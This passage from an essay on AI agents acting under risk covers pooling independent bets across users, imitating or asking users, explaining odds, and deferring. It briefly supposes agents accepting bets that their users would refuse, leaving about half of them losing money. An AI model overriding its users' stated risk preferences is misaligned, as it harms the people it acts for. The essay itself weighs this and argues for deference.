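Thoma argues that it can matter whether choices are judged one user at a time or as a group, even when the agents don't affect each other. Suppose 100 users are each offered an independent bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and each would refuse it. If their agents all accept, the users together gain $5,000 on average, and the chance that they lose money as a group is only about 1 in 2,300. Agents that copy their users' caution give up that gain, but if the agents accept, about half of the users lose $100 on a bet they didn't want.

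The wider perspective is convincing if one person faces all 100 bets or the users share the results, but much less so if each user keeps their own gain or loss. It also depends on the bets being independent. If a single market crash would make every agent lose at once, the group is no safer than one user.

### Imitating, asking, explaining or deferring

Imitation is less neutral than it sounds, because an agent that copies its user in new situations needs to know why they behave as they do. Suppose the user would sell an even chance of $100 for $40, and the agent is then offered $10 for a 10 per cent chance of $100. If diminishing value explains the user's choice, the gamble is worth $3.16 to them and the agent should sell. If CPT's weighting curve explains it, the gamble is worth $19.76 and the agent should refuse. Imitation also copies slips, so the agent should at least average over repeated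 choices before it copies them.

Asking users about their attitude to risk gives them a say, but their answers vary with how they are asked. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest classifying users broadly by risk attitude before modelling any individual in detail. This would be a reason for an assistant to begin with a cautious default and to ask about the decision at hand instead of risk in general.

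Besides asking, an assistant could explain the choice by stating the true odds, describing the options in a different way, or showing what would happen if the user made the same choice 100 times. The user then decides whether to change their mind. This is the best way to find out whether someone regards a probability weight as an error, but an explanation can also push them towards an answer. To guard against this, an assistant could do as Benjamin and colleagues did and sometimes question choices that are already consistent.

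Whether an explanation is worth the time depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that the user would, on reflection, call their low weight on the even chance a mistake. If the assistant sells the gamble for $40 and the weight was a mistake, the user loses $10. If it keeps the gamble and the weight wasn't a mistake, the user loses $4.64. Without further information, it should keep the gamble if

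10 × q > 4.64 × (1 − q)

which means that q is above 32 per cent. Even an explanation that revealed the answer with certainty would save the user at most about $3.20 on average. At the $29.51 an hour that Alsabah and colleagues used for investors' time, that pays for about six minutes. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, it would save up to $3,200 and would clearly be worth an afternoon.

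For small, frequent choices, the assistant can therefore explain once, agree on a rule with the user and apply it from then on. For a large choice that the user can't reverse, such as the operation, it should explain and then defer, even if the user remains more cautious than maximizing expected utility would require. The evidence on independence is too weak to justify overruling someone who understands the odds and still doesn't want to gamble.

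A self-driving car has no time to explain or defer to its passenger, so its developer has to choose its attitude to risk in advance. Because other people on the road share the danger, the passenger's willingness to take risks doesn't justify driving closer to those people.
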